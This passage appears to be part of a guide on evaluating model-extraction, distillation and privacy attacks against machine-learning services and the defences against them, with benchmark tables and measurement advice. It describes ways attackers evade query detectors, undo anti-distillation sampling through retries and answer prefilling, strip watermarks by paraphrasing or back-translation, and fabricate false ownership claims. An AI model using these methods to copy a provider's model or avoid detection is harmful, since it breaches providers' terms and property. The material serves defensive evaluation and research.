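Hayes and colleagues found the second pattern in practice. They tried to extract the 713 members that LiRA had correctly placed in its top 1,000. The easiest to extract had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being extracted per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

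*Beyond Indistinguishability* also found the opposite pattern, in which models could easily be made to produce some passages they had never trained on. Evaluators should therefore measure extraction on non-members too. If a model completes a form letter equally well whether or not it trained on that letter, the output reveals nothing private, but it may still harm a copyright owner.

### Guessing a missing column

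Evaluators of tabular models can often play the membership game as they would with images. They can split the rows at random, and small models take little enough compute to train many times for LiRA. They should first check for duplicate rows, since no attack can distinguish a member from an identical non-member. They should also be cautious about commonly used benchmark datasets. Carlini and colleagues put their results for two of these, Purchase and Texas, in an appendix because they considered the data too simple to support general conclusions.

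Tables also allow attribute inference, in which an attacker who knows most of a person's row tries to infer the missing value. For example, the attacker might know a borrower's income, age, address and loan decision, but not whether the borrower has a disability. The attacker can query the lender's model with each possible value and choose the one that makes the model most confident in the known decision.

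An attacker may guess a value correctly even if the model leaked nothing, because columns are often related. If disability is more common among older people, the attacker could make a reasonable guess from age alone. Statisticians call this imputation and use it to fill gaps in surveys. Evaluators therefore need an imputation baseline, which predicts the missing value from the other columns without the target model. It should have the same outside data as the attack.

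In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) ran this comparison on Texas-100X, a set of about 925,000 hospital records. The target model predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker tried to pick out 100 Hispanic patients from 10,000 patients whose records were in the training data. The table shows the percentage of correct choices by the number of similar records the attacker already had.

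| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Attack using the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Attack using the model's internals | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the model hardly helped the attacker. The three results are within each other's margins of error. An evaluator who reported only that the black-box attack was right 60% of the time would have attributed to the model what anyone with the same records could have inferred without it.

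The attacks appear to gain an advantage when the attacker has less data, but the black-box attack's advantage is small. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic, so picking 100 at random would be right about 28% of the time. With 50 records, imputation did worse than that, and the black-box attack did only slightly better, at 33%. Evaluators should report the random rate next to the imputation baseline, since a poor baseline is easy to beat. The attack on the model's internals did clearly better than both baselines, at 50%, but a customer who can only send queries couldn't use it.

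An attack that beats imputation may still reveal nothing specific to the people in the training data. The attacker may have learned a general pattern from the model, such as which procedures are more common among Hispanic patients, that applies equally to people outside the training data. To check, the evaluator can run the same attack on patients outside the training set. If it works equally well on them, removing one person's record from the training data would not protect that person.

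## Testing attacks against defences and on live services

An evaluator can wrongly credit a defence with stopping an attack that would have failed anyway, or an attack with beating a defence that had no effect. To avoid both mistakes, the evaluator has to run the same attack at least twice, once against the unprotected target and once against the protected one. The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues tests ten defences and makes this comparison for the six that alter the target's answers. The other four examine incoming queries or finished models, so the benchmark measures how well they distinguish attackers' queries from honest ones, or copies from other models.

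The defences have four different goals, so no single score can rank them.

| Goal | What the defender does | Measure | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect suspicious queries | Monitors incoming queries | Share of attack batches flagged, and share of honest batches wrongly flagged | MMD, PRADA, SEAT |
| Make answers less useful for training | Alters the answers | Change in the copy's accuracy and similarity to the target | ADS, DOGe, Trace Rewriting |
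| Leave a traceable signal in the copy | Hides a pattern in the answers | Detector score, compared with that of a copy trained on unmarked answers | ADFP, GINSEW, Radioactivity |
| Prove later that a model was copied | Questions the suspect model | How well the scores separate copies from other models | DuFFin |

In the benchmark, the traceable signals changed the copies' accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. The signals are meant to identify a copy, not to make it less accurate, so this small effect isn't a weakness.

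The target in these tests was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the substitute started as Qwen2.5-7B, and each attack had 1,000 queries.

### Detecting suspicious queries

The detectors examined queries in batches of 50. MMD and SEAT flagged every batch from QEDKS, an attack that generates questions from templates and earlier answers. But MMD flagged none of the batches from SeqKD, which takes its prompts from a pool of mostly real chatbot requests, and SEAT flagged only 5%. PRADA flagged none of the QEDKS batches and 5% of the SeqKD batches. An attacker who sends natural-looking questions could probably avoid all three detectors.

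The false alarm rates are very uncertain, because Liu and colleagues measured them on only four honest batches. PRADA's rate of 25% means it flagged one of the four. The other two detectors flagged none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 53% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

The researchers set the thresholds to flag roughly 5% of honest batches, which is far too many for a large service. Suppose a service receives a million batches a day, 1,000 of them from attackers, and its detector catches every attack. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 49,950 honest batches, so only 2% of those flagged are attacks. At a rate of 0.01%, it flags about 100 honest batches, and 91% of those flagged are attacks. Measuring such a low rate takes tens of thousands of honest batches. A 5% rate also affects individual customers. An honest customer who sends 20 batches has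 a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

Every attack batch in the benchmark contained only attack queries. A real attacker can mix them with ordinary requests or spread them over many accounts, so an evaluator should also test batches in which, say, five of the 50 queries are attacks.

Diao and colleagues designed a defence against attackers who use many accounts. It picks the random seed for each answer from the question's topic and the number of times that account has asked about the topic. A customer with one account gets answers that are statistically the same as without the defence. Accounts that ask similar questions get related answers, so extra accounts add less new training data. A test with a single account would not show this effect. The evaluator should also try an attacker who gives each account different topics, since few questions would then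 share a seed.

### Making answers less useful for training

Antidistillation sampling (ADS) steers the target towards tokens that should harm a model trained on them. DOGe retrains the target's final layer for a similar purpose, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each answer before the service releases it. The table shows how much each defence changed the copy's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Attack | Accuracy without a defence | Similarity without a defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
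|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | −0.019 | −0.83 | −1.07 | −0.34 |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 0.142 | −3.51 | +0.43 | −0.78 |
| SODA | 57.68% | 0.043 | +0.58 | −0.20 | −0.59 |

ADS clearly weakened QEDKS, whose similarity score also fell to −0.074. Anyone who tested ADS only against SODA would have concluded that it slightly helped the attacker. Most of the other changes are small enough to be due to chance.

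However, two of the three attacks achieved little even without a defence, so there was little for the defences to prevent. The outputs of SeqKD's copy, for example, were no more similar to the target's than unrelated English text would be. The substitute's accuracy before training is also missing, as it was in the attack comparison. An evaluator should confirm that an attack works on the unprotected target before testing defences against it.

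Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, also measures what a defence costs honest users:

distillation effectiveness = protected copy's score / unprotected copy's score

distillation cost = 1 − protected target's score / unprotected target's score.

A good defence would have low values for both. Jiang tested nine versions of paraphrasing, planting wrong answers, cutting answers short and removing the reasoning. Only removing the reasoning had much effect. It reduced the copy's score on a mathematics test from 67.8% to 31.4% (an effectiveness of 0.46), but did not reduce its coding ability. It also reduced the target's mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6% (a cost of 0.84).

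The fall in the target's score is odd, because deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change the final answer. Perhaps the deletion step also damaged many of the answers. If so, the copy may have done badly because it learned from damaged answers, and the experiment would provide little evidence about the value of hiding reasoning.

The effectiveness ratio also doesn't account for the substitute's starting score. According to Jiang, the copy's 31.4% was well below the substitute's score before training, so a real attacker would have kept the substitute as it was. Comparing gains over the starting score is more informative. If a substitute starts at 60% and reaches 68% without the defence but only 62% with it, the defence has prevented three-quarters of the gain, yet Jiang's ratio is 0.91, which makes the defence look like a failure.

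### Letting the attacker adapt

Jiang's attacker sends each prompt once and trains on whatever response it gets. A defence that fails against this attacker should also fail against a better one, but if the defence holds, the evaluator still has to try attackers who adapt.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained two copies on the same protected answers. They weighted all answers equally for the passive copy. For the adaptive copy, they weighted each answer in proportion to e^(ηv), where v estimates how much the answer would help on held-out problems and η controls how selective the attacker is. With η = 1, an answer with v = 2 counts about seven times as much as one with v = 0. They tested ADS and their own defence, PoE, which favours text to which a small model also assigns high probability. The scores are for school mathematics.

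| Defence | Target's accuracy | Passive copy | Adaptive copy | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93× |
| PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64× |

ADS appears to remove 23 points of accuracy in the passive test but only five in the adaptive one. Allouah and colleagues want evaluators to judge defences on the accuracy of an adaptive copy, the cost of generating answers, and the quality of the reasoning that users see. Their attacker needs held-out problems to estimate v, so the threat model should include those problems.

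Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, weakened ADS with even simpler methods. Deleting repeated passages from the answers recovered much of the lost accuracy and required no extra queries. They also let the attacker retry problems that the target had got wrong. With twice as many queries as prompts, the copy almost fully recovered from the three weakest settings of ADS. Some APIs let customers supply the start of an answer, and making every answer begin with "First" added about five more points.

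Libon and colleagues therefore ask anyone who claims that a defence works to state the number of queries, the number of different prompts, and what the API lets customers set and see. If the API changes, the defence needs to be tested again. For example, Anthropic no longer lets customers supply the start of an answer on its newer models.

They also suggest a way to choose the number of queries. If a defence makes the target wrong more often, honest users will have to retry too, and the attacker should get at least as many attempts as they do:

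query budget = number of prompts × average attempts an honest user needs for a correct answer.

If every attempt had an 80% chance of being right, users would need 1.25 attempts per prompt on average, or about 6,540 queries for 5,231 prompts. Real problems vary in difficulty, which raises the average.

The attacker may also keep training the copy by other means. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that a defence can look effective just after the copy has learned from the target, but lose its effect after further training. Evaluators should measure the copy before and after this further training. They should also give the same training to a model that never saw the target's answers, to find out how much of the copy's final score came from the target.

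In a June 2026 position paper, which Liu and colleagues summarise, Kurmanji and colleagues argue that benchmarks should test attacks and defences together under the limits of a real API. They would separate four tasks: choosing queries, training on a fixed set of answers, detecting the attack and intervening. With a fixed set of answers, a better copy must come from better training. But a fixed set can't test a service that starts altering its answers when it detects suspicious queries, so the other tasks need a target that responds during the test. The paper has no experiments, and the October benchmark doesn't include a defence that changes its answers during an attack.

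### Tracing a signal into the copy

At each step, the Radioactivity defence uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary, and makes the target more likely to choose tokens from that quarter. A copy may pick up the same bias. In 1,000 tokens from an unmarked model, about 250 should fall in the selected quarter, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a count of 300 would be strong evidence of a mark. The detector reports a p-value, the probability that an unmarked model would score at least as high.

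| Attack | p-value, copy trained on unmarked answers | p-value, copy trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.0275 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

An owner who tested only the marked QEDKS copy would have reported a p-value of about 1 in 39 million and thought the defence had worked. The unmarked copy had almost the same p-value, so the mark can't be the explanation. At the usual 5% threshold, the detector would also have flagged the unmarked SODA copy and missed the marked one. Repeated phrases are a possible cause. If the calculation treats every token as separate evidence, it can count the same chance matches many times.

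The other two signals did no better. ADFP's detector found nothing in the SeqKD and SODA copies and almost nothing in the QEDKS copy. GINSEW's score rose for QEDKS but remained below the score of an unmarked SODA copy.

Training may not always erase such signals. Diao and colleagues cite earlier work that detected a watermark in a trained model even when only a small part of its training data carried the mark. The benchmark's copies were trained on just 1,000 answers, which may have been too few for them to pick up a watermark. The benchmark doesn't report running each detector on the marked answers themselves, which would be a useful check. If a detector finds no watermark there, the fault is in the set-up, and training didn't erase the mark.

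An attacker can also rewrite the answers before training on them, to try to remove the signal. Liu and colleagues tried paraphrasing the answers with the DIPPER model and translating them into French and back. They count a signal as removed only if a copy trained on the marked answers scored higher on the detector than one trained on unmarked answers, and rewriting then lowered that score. ADFP and GINSEW both fail the first condition, because ADFP's score was always zero and GINSEW's marked copy scored lower than the unmarked one.

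That leaves Radioactivity. These tests used SeqKD with the benchmark's Llama models.

| Answers used for training | p-value | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 0.901 | 58.29% | 0.374 |
| Marked | 0.309 | 58.05% | 0.377 |
| Marked, then paraphrased | 0.528 | 56.05% | 0.173 |
| Marked, then back-translated | 0.797 | 48.62% | 0.088 |

Back-translation weakened the signal most, but it also lowered the attacker's accuracy by 9.4 points and removed most of the copy's similarity to the target. The attacker had no need to rewrite the answers, though, because the p-value without rewriting was 0.309, far too weak to accuse anyone. A stricter rule would require the marked copy to cross the detection threshold before any rewriting is tested.

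The loss of accuracy also seems to come more from poor translation than from removing the signal. Back-translation reduced accuracy by 11.4 points with ADFP and 5.2 with GINSEW, although neither had left a signal to remove. An attacker who used a better translator, or who left formulas and code untranslated, might lose much less.

### False accusations

The agreement scores on 508 multiple-choice questions reported earlier come from DuFFin, a defence that uses high agreement with the target as evidence of copying. But Mistral-7B-Instruct, an unrelated model from another developer, agreed with the target on 36% of the questions, a higher rate than two of the three copies. Across three copies and four models not involved in any attack, the AUC was 0.167, much worse than guessing, so the test would usually have flagged the wrong model.

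A dishonest owner can produce false evidence that another model was copied from theirs. In many ownership tests, the owner registers a set of inputs and their model's unusual answers to them. If a suspect model gives enough of the same answers, a judge concludes that it is a copy. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) registered adversarial examples that fool many independently trained image classifiers in the same way. In realistic settings, their false claims succeeded against every ownership test they evaluated. The models they falsely claimed were stolen included the one behind Amazon's Rekognition service.

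A timestamp on the registered inputs doesn't prevent this, because the accuser can prepare them before the other model exists. The result also depends on how the judge chooses the threshold. Suppose three independent models match 5%, 8% and 12% of the registered answers, and three real copies match 60%, 75% and 90%.

| How the judge sets the threshold | Threshold | False claim with a 50% match | Real copy altered to match only 55% |
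|---|---|---|---|
| Highest independent model | 12% | Succeeds | Caught |
| Average of all six | 42% | Succeeds | Caught |
| Lowest real copy | 60% | Fails | Escapes |

No threshold in this invented example handles both cases correctly. Judges could also run the accuser's inputs on several independent models and reject the claim if those models match too. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that three other ownership tests were vulnerable to false claims, and proposes a fingerprint designed to resist them. Evaluators of such tests should report how often each test flags independent models as stolen, both with inputs chosen honestly and with inputs chosen by a dishonest accuser.

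### What a live service can show

A local test gives researchers full control, but it may leave out a real service's filters, monitoring and usage limits. Testing the live service includes them, but researchers no longer control the target.

The provider may replace the model during the test. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A researcher who didn't notice such a change could train a copy on answers from two different models. An evaluator can request a fixed model version and send the same 200 multiple-choice questions every day. If agreement with the first day's answers drops from 97% to 85%, something has probably changed, and the evaluator should analyse the answers from before and after the drop separately. Alternating between two attacks is a safer way to compare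 them than running one in May and the other in June.

An outsider also doesn't have the provider's test data and can't switch off its defences.

| Question | On a live service | On a local replica |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the copy agree with the target? | Measurable on the evaluator's own inputs | Measurable |
| What do the queries cost? | Measurable | Estimated from list prices |
| How accurate is the copy on the provider's own test set? | Needs the provider's help | Measurable on the replica's test set |
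| How much did a defence reduce copying? | Needs the provider to switch it off | Measurable |
| How often does a detector flag honest customers? | Needs the provider's logs | Roughly measurable with public conversations |
| Was a record in the training data? | Needs the provider's records | Measurable |

A replica should copy the service's type of model and its interface, including length limits and any hidden or summarised reasoning. The evaluator can do most of the work on the replica, then run a small live test to check whether the results carry over. Even a well-planned live test can leave a comparison incomplete if the provider changes the service. Javaheri and colleagues had no baseline for one of three commercial models because the provider had fixed the weakness they needed to obtain it, so they had to infer the likely result from the other two.

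### Permission, disclosure and publication

Terms of service may forbid the test. Jiang notes that providers explicitly prohibit distillation, and the terms apply even to researchers with good intentions. The safest options are to get the provider's written permission or to attack a target the researchers own, as Tramèr and colleagues did on Amazon's service. The law may change too. CNAS reports that a US bill to identify, punish and deter adversarial distillation by "entities of concern" passed a House committee unanimously in April 2026. Researchers should get legal advice before a live test, especially if they work across borders.

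If a test reveals a weakness, the researchers should tell the provider before publishing and allow time for a fix. Javaheri and colleagues disclosed their results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which approved publication. The team released its code except for the part that extracted hidden reasoning. Researchers should also be careful with any copy they make of a model, because publishing a good one could do harm that a later fix to the API wouldn't undo. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the law protects models as trade secrets, and that an owner can't enforce that protection once a model has leaked.

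Researchers should publish the threat model, the exact model versions and dates, the prompts, the settings and the number of runs so that others can repeat the work. They should also report scores for the substitute before training, the unprotected copy and the protected copy. Saved answers are especially useful after a live test, because the provider may withdraw the model. If the terms allow researchers to release those answers, others can still repeat the training. The October benchmark is easier to reproduce because Liu and colleagues attacked only open models. They also released their code and configuration files, and recorded the software versions and checksums for each run.

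Negative results should be published too. In *DistillGuard*, 26 of the 27 combinations of defence and test gave little or no protection, a finding that could save a provider from paying to paraphrase every answer. But a null result is useful only if the experiment could have found an effect. In the October benchmark, each average accuracy has a standard error of 0.47 points, so the difference between two copies has a standard error of about 0.66 points if the errors are independent. The benchmark could therefore easily miss a defence that lowers a copy's accuracy by one point.
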